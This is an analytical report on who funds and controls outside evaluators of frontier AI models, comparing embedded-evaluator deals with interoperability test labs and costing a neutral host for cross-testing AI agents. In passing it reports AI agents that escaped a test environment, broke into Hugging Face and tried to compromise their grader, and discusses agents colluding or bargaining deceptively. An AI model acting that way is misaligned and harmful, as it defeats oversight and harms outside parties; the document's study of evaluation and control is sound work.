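Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, run most of the published evaluations themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, identifies who ran and who funded each evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations internally. Outside evaluators ran the other 166 or so, roughly two per system card.

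The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some take money from developers whose models they help evaluate. A small group of foundations, companies and governments provides much of the funding. The funding was significantly more concentrated than it would be if money reached evaluators at random.

Funding may be concentrated only because few organisations have wanted to pay for this work, so the concentration isn't evidence of bias. But one funder's withdrawal could hurt several evaluators at once, and a second opinion is worth less if the same foundation also paid for the first.

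The study could use only information that evaluators and funders disclose. Because it starts from the evaluations in system cards, it would miss a test that a developer commissioned and then left out, much as investors don't see ratings that a bond issuer chooses not to publish. Counting evaluations also gives a two-day exercise the same weight as a two-month investigation.

Outside evaluators are scarce. Brundage and colleagues describe specialised AI auditing as a much younger field than ordinary security auditing, and the main organisations they identify are all in the United States and the United Kingdom. Many specialise, as Apollo Research does in deception and SecureBio in biological risks. Long queues gave Europe's notified bodies bargaining power because device makers needed a certificate by law. Scarcity probably gives AI evaluators less, since a developer with no such duty can release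 its model without an outside evaluation.

### Anthropic's contract with Accenture

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has chosen vendor-pays funding for its first embedded evaluator, an outside assessor that works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. In September 2026 it gave the job to the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Faculty will try to make the models misbehave, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning whether they act as people intend. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years.

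Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, but AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes Anthropic's view that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic had already proposed this in June. For now, Anthropic plans to try different funding arrangements with different evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*.

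Anthropic says the work is too urgent to wait for a better system. That is a reasonable argument for paying Accenture now, and a voluntary pool would need other developers to join. But lack of money is not the obstacle, since Anthropic's planned investment averages at least $200 million a year, four times the most that Koivula and Tlaie expected a leading company to pay into their pooled fund. Anthropic could also have kept paying while giving up some other decisions, for example by letting an outside body choose the evaluator or by signing a contract it couldn't end early.

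Anthropic and Accenture do a lot of other business together. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). TechInformed reported that tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture was the tool's largest user by the time of the evaluation deal, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

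Accenture is therefore a buyer of the product it will test, which makes it closer to a second party than a third party in ANSI's classification. Buyers normally want to hear about faults, so Accenture should have a reason to look for them. But it also earns money by helping other companies use Claude, and it could lose that work if it publicly reported that Claude was unsafe, even if Anthropic never complained. In the earlier inequality, *V* therefore includes much more than the evaluation fees. These incentives encourage Accenture to be frank in private reports and milder in public ones.

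Anthropic's contract with Accenture isn't exclusive, which reduces the problem somewhat. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that it will work with other evaluators and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. A second evaluator could check Accenture's work if it examined the same questions, and the check would be stronger if someone other than Anthropic chose that evaluator.

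### METR's refusal of company money

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit, says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. AFP reports that Anthropic is discussing a trial in which METR would carry out parts of an embedded evaluation with its own money.

This policy removes the risk of losing a fee, but METR still needs developers to give it access. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices. As Reuters reported in October, they planned to be there for two days but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts of the agents' activity only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

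The team also had only three researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and there was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". A larger team or a longer stay would have helped, but how long they could stay depended on OpenAI's invitation.

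OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They told Reuters that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

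METR and Redwood's admission is unusually direct evidence that an evaluator can hold back without being paid, because they had little reason to invent something that weakens their own report. It doesn't show that they changed a major finding, and they stand by their conclusions. They said they worried about whether future investigations would happen at all, a problem that more generous donors could not solve.

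The table compares this investigation with Accenture's contract.

| Decision | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the money? | Anthropic | METR, which takes no company money |
| Who lets the evaluator in? | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who decides what the evaluator sees? | Anthropic, with details still to be settled | OpenAI, which supplied more after METR and Redwood found gaps |
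| Who decides whether the evaluator comes back? | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who can change the public report? | Anthropic may have a right of approval | METR and Redwood edit it; OpenAI can redact confidential information |

Access can also be worth money to an evaluator that charges nothing. Suppose donors give a non-profit $12 million a year because it can examine unreleased models from three developers. If losing one developer's cooperation cost it a third of its donations for three years, *V* would be $12 million. If honesty raised the chance of losing that cooperation by 5 percentage points, it would cost the non-profit $600,000 on average. A donor-funded evaluator has one advantage over Accenture, because some donors might give more if a developer punished it for being honest.

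### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it invited experts to test its models. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, went further and promised independent evaluators "employee-like access," according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

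On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering source code, training data, monitoring systems, checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) and discussions with researchers. What each assessor receives depends on its assignment. The table draws on the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi.

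| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the employees they can speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | One training run; narrower than METR's own proposal |
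| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Training runs, using tools that analyse a model's inner workings | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Within these limits, METR can set its own priorities for the training run and choose its own experiments. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo can suggest employees to interview.

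Even so, the terms are well short of what Altman promised. thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. He welcomes the agreements as a first step, but thinks Goodfire's looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

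Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said interviews matter because employees can point out what an assessor has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

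Employees may be reluctant to talk to assessors in any case. In October OpenAI dismissed three staff for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. thezvi writes that all three had been closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face attack. Whichever account is right, the remaining employees now have reason to be careful about what they tell assessors.

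A developer that chooses who gets interviewed has much the same advantage as PIP had when it knew the dates of TÜV's visits. The developer can prepare for the questions and keep the assessor away from people who know about a problem. An assessor with a list of all relevant staff could pick some at random, which would make preparation harder while preserving most of the confidentiality.

### Arguments over publication

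How much the public learns depends on the contract. METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents between 21 July and 11 August 2026. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the two non-profits had agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

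Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, reported that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, one of the people said.

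Anthropic told Reuters that the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

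Anthropic's distinction would give it the most control over new evaluators, whose independence the public has had the least chance to judge. If Faculty counts as a new evaluator, Anthropic could approve the reports of a firm it also pays. A probationary period makes sense for security, since a new evaluator may not know which technical details would help a competitor. But Anthropic could protect those details with a right to redact them, without approving the rest of the report.

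Both companies have legitimate secrets to protect. Embedded staff might learn how a model was trained and take that knowledge to a rival. But the same facts can be relevant to safety. A finding that a training method rewards deception, for example, might be impossible to explain without describing the method. One of Reuters' sources said such overlaps had led to arguments and redactions.

When a redaction is disclosed, readers can draw some conclusions from what is missing, as buyers do with missing certificates in Stahl and Strausz's model. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI applies this idea to interviews. If an employee tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

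The refusal is hard to interpret, because OpenAI might be hiding a fault or protecting a trade secret. An arbitrator who saw the full evidence could tell readers which it was. Without an arbitrator, a developer could more easily get away with an unjustified refusal if many other refusals were justified.

Some other precautions under discussion could make evaluators more dependent on developers. One is to have a developer's employees observe the embedded teams, which might discourage other staff from speaking freely. Another is to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If that applied to whole organisations rather than individuals, each organisation would depend on a single developer.

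### The evaluators' own conditions

Evaluators have also written their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group whose members include METR and Transluce, began work in December 2025. Its AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the standard covers access to models, pay that depends on the result, and recusal, in which someone with a conflict of interest stands aside.

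Under AEF-1, the developer must not have "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest, including certain shareholdings, and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

The forum's September 2026 open letter deals specifically with embedded evaluators. More than 100 researchers had signed it by 18 September, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Reuters later put the number above 200. The signatories want evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. AFP reports three minimum conditions for independence: frontier AI companies shouldn't own or govern the evaluator, have other significant commercial business with it, or tie any reward to its findings.

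Accenture appears to fail the second condition because of its other business with Anthropic. But the three conditions would still allow a developer to choose an evaluator, pay it a flat fee and decide whether to hire it again. The usual safeguards for product laboratories have the same limitation. Protection from retaliation could do more if it covered a developer's decision not to rehire an evaluator. That would be hard to enforce, because a developer can nearly always give another reason for choosing someone else.

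### Job offers, rival investors and donors

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 has serious gaps. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he objects that AEF-1's employment question covers only people who work for the evaluator and a developer at the same time. It doesn't cover a job that ended last month, past consulting or a pending offer. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the 48 months before an article's submission as relevant.

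In one of Bak-Coleman's examples, a member of the team behind METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet the answer to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment was "No". His source is the disclosure section of METR's report, so METR seems to have disclosed the conflict even though the checklist had no question about it. In another example, a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR contributed to a report that evaluated OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist didn't mention his previous job.

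These criticisms of the checklist are convincing and easy to address by adding two questions, one about the past four years and one about any current job talks. But a ban on former employees would exclude many qualified evaluators, because AI companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models. It would be more practical for evaluators to disclose past jobs and stand aside from judgements about a recent employer. Someone negotiating a job with the developer has a stronger conflict of interest, and there is little reason to let them work on the evaluation at all.

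Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 doesn't expressly ban a developer's competitor from controlling an assessor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four assessors. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't prevent the assessment. The public announcements don't indicate that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Any bias from the investment might make Goodfire too harsh on OpenAI, while the hope of more work from OpenAI might make it too lenient, and the two wouldn't necessarily cancel out.

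*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps links between AI companies, wealthy investors, their foundations and the forum's twelve members. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support the evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has similarly questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

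METR's policy covers AI companies and executives but not foundations, so METR could follow it and still receive money from someone with a large stake in Anthropic. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He thinks this misses the point, because the public has to be able to trust the whole structure. He cites METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

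Bak-Coleman compares the arrangement to charities linked to oil companies funding environmental inspectors. The comparison is fair about how the arrangement looks, but it oversimplifies donors' motives. Donors who fear AI may prefer alarming reports, and a donor with a stake in Anthropic could also welcome criticism of OpenAI. His map shows that the connections exist, but not that they have changed any results. Comparing how evaluators with and without links to a developer judged the same model would be a useful test, though the field may be too small for many such comparisons.

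According to Bak-Coleman, some people involved in the forum responded to his first article by pointing him to AEF-1. He replied in a second article, arguing that AEF-1 also can't deal with the use of future access to influence an evaluation, and that it lets donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Evaluators could fix the donor problem themselves by publishing each major donor's relevant investments or refusing gifts from donors who won't disclose them. Fixing the access problem depends on the developers.

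### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes their pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The one-page text doesn't explain how to carry out these reviews, according to Reuters.

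A developer could therefore choose and pay its evaluator, limit what the evaluator sees, keep the report private and still claim to have kept its promise. Accenture's contract with Anthropic and METR's self-funded work could both satisfy such a promise, although they create different conflicts of interest. According to ITPro, OpenAI says its agreements with the four assessors support its commitments under the accord.

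Binding rules would need to be more specific about payment and access. If a levy replaced company fees, Anthropic would no longer control Accenture's income from evaluations, but the two companies' other business with each other would be unaffected. The levy would do even less for METR, which already works without company fees. METR would gain more from a legal right to see the evidence, choose which staff to interview and return after publishing a report the company disliked.

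## How hosts of multi-vendor interoperability tests are funded

A laboratory that certifies a smoke alarm has one client with a stake in the result, but the host of an interoperability test has several, because it tests whether products from competing manufacturers work together. If a new drive crashes a server, the drive maker and the server maker would each prefer the host to find the other's product at fault.

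This rivalry gives the host some protection, because the host can't excuse one client without blaming another. Suppose the server maker pays the host $60,000 a year and the drive maker pays $20,000. The host then has a reason to blame the drive. Equal fees would remove that reason, but they wouldn't give the host a reason to tell customers about the crash, and both companies may prefer that it doesn't.

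Fault can also be hard to assign. A drive that fails with seven servers out of eight is probably faulty. If it fails with only one, and that server works with every other drive, either product could be at fault. The host can test each product separately against the standard, but both may pass. Digital Catapult's *SONIC Labs End of programme impact report 2026* (2026), which covers tests of mobile-network equipment, notes that vendors can interpret the same specification differently. If they do, the standard may need fixing.

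### Membership fees at the University of New Hampshire

The University of New Hampshire InterOperability Laboratory (UNH-IOL) opened in 1988 and tests networking and storage products. UNH-IOL says more than 100 students work there alongside full-time staff. Companies buy an annual membership for each technology they want tested. The University of New Hampshire's *25 years of technological testing and training future generations of engineers* describes the laboratory as self-sustaining, with hundreds of member companies.

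One of these memberships covers NVMe, a standard for connecting solid-state drives to computers. The laboratory said in an old TechRadar interview, *The future for NVMe technology, and how UNH-IOL advances its progress*, that it cost $19,000 a year, including test software and entry to "plugfests", where engineers from rival companies connect their products. The June 2026 plugfest was open only to companies with an active NVMe membership, according to UNH-IOL's *NVMe® Plugfest #25* (2026). Each company could bring two devices and put any others on a waiting list, which helps stop a large company from taking over the event.

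The rules can be looser for other technologies. UNH-IOL's *Usage Agreement Document* (2018) lets the laboratory admit non-members to test events for a fee, and companies can buy a single test instead of a year's membership.

UNH-IOL writes the NVMe test specifications with NVM Express, the industry group behind the standard. Products that pass every mandatory test can join a public Integrators List, but only if their makers belong to both organisations, according to UNH-IOL's *NVM Express Integrator's List 101* (2022). The list had 584 products by 2025, according to UNH-IOL's *Advancing NVMe Technology* (2025). The laboratory told TechRadar that some computer makers would buy only listed products, which gives drive makers a strong reason to pay for membership.

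When two products fail together at a group event, the companies must report the problem to the laboratory. If a company thinks its product isn't at fault, the laboratory sends a description of the problem to the technical contacts for all the products involved. The usage agreement doesn't provide for a public verdict. A staff member told NH Business Review's *Plugged in* that the laboratory is "the neutral ground" and helps mediate.

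Companies can publish their own results, but they can't release negative information about another company's product without a written agreement, apart from narrow exceptions such as information that is already public. They also can't claim to be the first or only company to pass a test. Without such rules, few companies would risk connecting an unfinished product to a competitor's, but the rules also mean that buyers see only the passing results.

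Members vote on changes to these rules, and a major change needs a two-thirds majority. Anyone who doesn't vote within 30 days counts as voting yes. With 200 members, it would take at least 67 no votes to stop a major change. This gives the laboratory more control over its rules than the two-thirds threshold alone would, and a few large members would struggle to block a change by themselves.

### ETSI's Plugtests and European Commission support

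The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has run interoperability events called Plugtests since 1999. It holds about 12 a year, most lasting three to five days, and plans the programme with its members. Non-members can take part, and a non-disclosure agreement covers the testing. For a 2026 event in its electronic signature series, ETSI excluded any organisation that hadn't also signed its rules of engagement.

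ETSI both writes standards and tests products against them, so the results go back to the committees responsible for the standards. If two products fail because a standard is ambiguous, the committee can correct it without blaming either company. But testing against its own standards could also make ETSI reluctant to find fault with them, though the engineers whose products failed would have good reason to point out any faults.

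Most of ETSI's income comes from members' annual contributions, with some from the European Commission and the European Free Trade Association. The Commission also supports particular events, and has done so for tests of railway communications. ETSI (2024) announced that the Commission would co-fund tests in Málaga of systems that let vehicles exchange data with each other and with roadside equipment. ETSI organised these with the 5G Automotive Association, an industry group. In 2015 the Commission's research centre in Ispra, Italy, hosted tests of electric-car charging systems, with help from an EU research project (CORDIS, *V2G (Vehicle to Grid) Plugtests™*).

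Public money makes these events less dependent on vendors. It also gives the European Commission influence over which technologies ETSI tests, though that is a much weaker power than deciding who passes.

ETSI's larger members pay more and get more votes. In one of its fee schedules, companies in the top class, with relevant turnover above €8 billion, pay €162,450 a year for 29 votes, or about €5,600 per vote. Companies with turnover between €701 million and €1.35 billion pay €48,900 for 10 votes, or about €4,900 per vote. Companies in the top class have fewer votes relative to their turnover, but still nearly three times as many as those in the second group, which are also large.

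This system led to a dispute over standards, though not over Plugtests results. In its 2022 standardisation strategy, the Commission complained that some multinational companies had more votes in ETSI than the bodies that represent all interested parties. The EU then changed the law so that only national standards bodies could make the main decisions on standards the Commission had requested. ETSI could keep its weighted votes for other work.

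### CableLabs and the companies that buy the equipment

CableLabs, an American non-profit founded in 1988, gets its funding from cable operators, which buy modems and other network equipment. According to CableLabs' *Frequently Asked Questions*, the operators' dues depend on their cable revenue. Manufacturers can't become members, but they can take part for free in working groups that draft specifications and test plans.

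Kyrio, a CableLabs subsidiary, runs the certification tests. A Certification Board then decides whether a product complies with the specification, either for retail sale or for purchase by cable operators. CableLabs' *Become a Member* lists the chance to join these boards as a membership benefit. Cable operators, who buy the manufacturers' products, can therefore help judge the results of tests that the manufacturers help write.

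Like other buyers, operators want to hear about faults. They also want products from different manufacturers to work together, so that they can change supplier. They have little reason to favour one manufacturer unless they have already bought a lot of its equipment.

The interests of the cable operators that fund CableLabs can conflict with those of households, however. Operators earned money by leasing set-top boxes, which customers would no longer need if they could buy a television that plugged straight into the cable network. Rules that the US Federal Communications Commission adopted in 2003 let a television manufacturer have its first model tested by a qualified independent laboratory instead of one that represented cable operators. A manufacturer that competes with a host's funders may need another place to test its products, though the rules don't show that CableLabs had treated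 anyone unfairly.

### SONIC Labs and the British government

SONIC Labs tested equipment for Open RAN, a way of building the radio part of a mobile network from components made by different companies. The British government paid for the testing because it wanted more suppliers. After the government restricted vendors it considered a security risk, operators relied mainly on Ericsson and Nokia for large networks.

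Digital Catapult, a British innovation organisation, ran the laboratory with Ofcom, the communications regulator. Between 2021 and 2026 it ran 82 product tests with 27 vendors and built 50 complete systems. Vendors joined in groups called cohorts. Digital Catapult defined the test methods, and its staff worked with the vendors' engineers to connect and test the products. It shared results only with the participating vendors.

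The government didn't sell network equipment, so it had little reason to favour one vendor. But it wanted Open RAN to succeed, and it shared a goal with operators to carry 35% of mobile traffic over open networks by 2030. That could have encouraged the laboratory to exaggerate how well the technology worked.

The published findings on SONIC Labs were mixed. The government's 2022 case study, *SmartRAN Open Network Interoperability Centre (SONIC) Labs*, reported that integrating and deploying an Open RAN system had been harder than expected. Digital Catapult's final report says that established suppliers added some open features to their products in 2024, but that this didn't increase the number of suppliers. It also claims that testing brought forward vendors' product plans by six to nine months. That claim deserves more caution because it comes from the organisation that ran the programme,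 and the report doesn't compare these vendors with similar ones that didn't take part.

### What happens when a large payer leaves

If 40 companies each paid $19,000 for NVMe testing, UNH-IOL would lose 2.5% of that income when one left. Losing the company's equipment could be worse, because if it took away a popular server, drive makers could no longer test against it at the lab. A laboratory employee told Kennedy (2015), in *University of New Hampshire Lab Tests Tech Products*, that companies provide 99% of the equipment.

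UNH-IOL protects itself by requiring each annual member to leave a representative product in the laboratory for at least 18 months, and to support and update it for 18 months after the member's last renewal. If a membership lapses for three months, the company has two years to collect its equipment, after which the university owns it. A company that leaves in anger can't immediately stop its rivals from testing against its products, though the equipment will eventually go out of date.

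ETSI would lose €162,450 if a company in its top contribution class left. That is more than three times what a member in the €48,900 class pays, but ETSI has hundreds of members and some public funding. The company could stop contributing and still bring its products to Plugtests, because non-members can attend.

CableLabs is probably more exposed to the loss of a single member. If dues were proportional to revenue, the departure of an operator that earned 30% of the members' total revenue would remove 30% of the dues. Admitting manufacturers to replace that money would change who controls CableLabs. The operator would have reason to stay, though, because by leaving it would lose influence over equipment it would still have to buy.

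SONIC Labs relied on one main funder, which extended the programme for a third year and then for a fourth and final year, 2025/26. In August 2026, Digital Catapult's *SONIC Labs* still described the laboratory as government-funded but also advertised "Test-as-a-Service" to help vendors prepare for certification. If vendors' fees replace government funding, the laboratory will have to manage the conflict of interest that public funding avoided.

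Companies can also leave for reasons unrelated to money or test results, and a host that keeps a departing member's equipment still can't require its engineers to attend. In August 2021, Nokia paused its technical work in the O-RAN Alliance, which writes Open RAN specifications. Some of the alliance's Chinese members were on a US trade blacklist, and Nokia feared penalties for working with them. Nokia resumed work the next month after the alliance changed its participation rules.

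### Early tests with several AI developers

AI developers have also tried testing their products together, though a developer helped run each of these three early examples.

In 2024, Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, helped organise the Concordia Contest. Entrants submitted AI agents that had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in simulated social situations. This was a simple form of cross-testing, because the organisers wanted to see how agents built by different people behaved towards one another. But the entrants built their agents with DeepMind's software, which avoided many of the problems of connecting separate commercial systems.

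In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. They didn't need an outside host, but each company was judging a competitor. They also tested the models separately rather than having them interact.

In August 2025, Kaggle, a data-science platform owned by Google, held a chess tournament for eight general-purpose AI models. Google entered two of them, and OpenAI's o3 won. Google's ownership of Kaggle mattered less because anyone could check the moves. If two agents failed to complete a purchase in an interoperability test, the organiser would have to decide which one caused the failure, and would have a conflict of interest if one was its own.

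### Who governs the agent protocols

Agents from different developers need shared protocols, which are rules for exchanging messages and using tools. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, now oversees two important ones. In June 2025, Google gave it the Agent2Agent protocol, which agents use to communicate with each other. That December, Anthropic gave the Linux Foundation's new Agentic AI Foundation the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI systems to tools and data.

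Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were among the Agentic AI Foundation's top-tier members when it began. The foundation's governing board decides on the budget and new projects, and the maintainers of each project control its technical direction. Linux Foundation projects commonly let each top-tier member appoint a director, while members that pay less together elect a smaller number.

This separation gives the maintainers some protection from the companies that provide the money. It would protect a test programme less, because a board that controls the budget can decide which tests to fund without changing the protocol.

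## Funding a neutral host for cross-testing AI agents

A neutral host would test AI agents from different developers together without belonging to any of those developers. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain why companies can't do this testing alone. A company can't see inside other organisations' agents or simulate them accurately. It can build stand-ins, but the results will depend on its guesses about how the other organisations built their agents. Some failures, such as collusion and deceptive bargaining, appear only when the agents have goals that really conflict. Reid and colleagues therefore want a permanent test environment where agents from several organisations can interact over long periods.

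### What the host has to pay for

One of Reid and colleagues' examples shows why the host needs skilled investigators. A company's agent spends several days negotiating to buy server hardware. The company mistakenly sets the agent's spending limit at $20,000, then lowers it to $10,000 partway through the negotiation. The agent checks the limit only at the start, so it agrees to pay more than $10,000.

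The buyer's agent should have checked again. But the seller's agent could have asked for confirmation, and the marketplace could have allowed time to cancel. If three different developers built these, each could blame the other two. *DCFA* (2026), a paper on tracing failures among AI agents, looks for the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction could have prevented the failure. Taken literally, this definition would make the employee who typed $20,000 responsible. The host would need published rules for such cases and staff to apply them.

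Software can help assign fault, but *DCFA* describes existing methods as often shallow and less accurate on long records. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, gives one reason: a small early error can spread from agent to agent and hide where the failure began. The software may also favour one developer. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research showing that language models used as judges prefer text they would have written themselves. If the host used one member's model to assign fault, that member's agent could gain an advantage unrelated to fees.

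Cross-testing puts agents in contact with one another, so the host needs computers it can isolate. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test environment, and they also tried to compromise the system grading them. The host should also keep its own record of the agents' messages, because a developer could alter logs on its own servers.

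The computing bill depends mainly on the number of pairs of developers. With *n* developers there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so eight developers give 28. If each developer enters two versions of its agent, there are 112 combinations to test. There are also 56 groups of three developers, which matter if a failure occurs only when more than two agents interact.

Each pair needs many runs, because an agent doesn't behave the same way every time. If a failure happens in 2% of runs, 20 runs have a one-in-three chance of revealing it, and about 150 runs have a 95% chance. With ten tasks, that means about 1,500 runs per pair.

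Kalkar and colleagues say that evaluators should reassess a model whenever its developer deploys a new version. In cross-testing, each update means retesting the seven pairs, out of 28, that include the updated agent. If all eight developers update their agents four times a year, the host has to run 28 first rounds and 224 repeat rounds. At an invented price of $10 per run, these 252 rounds would cost about $3.8 million a year.

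The table puts that figure into an invented budget.

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Secure facilities and equipment | $2.0 million |
| Computing and model use | $3.8 million |
| Engineers and investigators | $4.0 million |
| Back-checks by a second laboratory | $1.0 million |
| Management, legal work and publication | $1.2 million |
| Total | $12.0 million |

The host could save money by testing only a random sample of pairs after minor updates. But it would have to decide for itself which updates were minor, since developers would have a reason to play them down.

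### How rivalry changes the conflict of interest

An alarm maker has no reason to complain when its testing laboratory is lenient, and its competitors don't see the tests. Developers who use a cross-testing host would see some of one another's results, and each would watch for signs that the host was favouring the others.

Suppose eight members each pay $1.5 million a year. If the host wrongly clears one member's agent to keep that member's fee, it will often have to blame another member's agent. It then risks losing some of the $10.5 million that the other seven pay. In the earlier inequality, the rivals increase *p*, the chance that leniency is exposed, at no cost to the host.

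This protection is much weaker when a misleading result suits every member. For example, agents from several developers might sell the same product in a test and settle on a high price without anyone telling them to. The developers would have no quarrel with one another, because the harm would fall on the buyers, who aren't members. If the host left this finding out of its report, no member would have a reason to object. Publishing it could annoy all eight members at once and put the whole $12 million at risk.

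Rivalry between developers should make the host treat them fairly relative to one another, but it gives the host little reason to be strict with all of them. Credit rating agencies faced a similar temptation to be lenient during the mortgage boom.

Members also share an interest in keeping newcomers out. A $1.5 million fee is 0.015% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion a year, but 30% for a start-up that earns $5 million. If large customers bought only agents that the host had tested, as some computer makers buy only drives on the NVMe list, a start-up that couldn't afford the fee would lose sales however good its agent was. Users would have fewer agents to choose from, and they would be less safe because the start-up's agent would still meet the members' agents online, even though no one had tested them together.

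### Four ways to pay

| Source of money | Who can threaten the budget? | Who might be shut out? | How soon could it start? | Does it work across borders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member fees | The largest members | Developers that can't afford the fee | Within months, once enough developers agree | Yes, unless sanctions or export rules stop members working together |
| One government | Ministers or legislators | Developers from rival countries | At the next budget, or sooner at an existing institute | Poorly |
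| A levy | The legislature, and any regulator that controls the rate or budget | Few developers, if the charge depends on size | Probably after several years | Only for developers the law can reach |
| A mixture of fees and grants from several governments | Any payer, but each controls less of the money | Few developers, if grants keep fees low | Within months on fees, with grants added later | Best, if the governments are not all allies |

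Member fees are the quickest option. Competing developers have shown they can agree to pay for a joint body, because they already fund the Agentic AI Foundation together. But fees leave the host most exposed to the shared interests described above. Sanctions can also disrupt an international membership even when the members get along, as when Nokia paused its work for the O-RAN Alliance.

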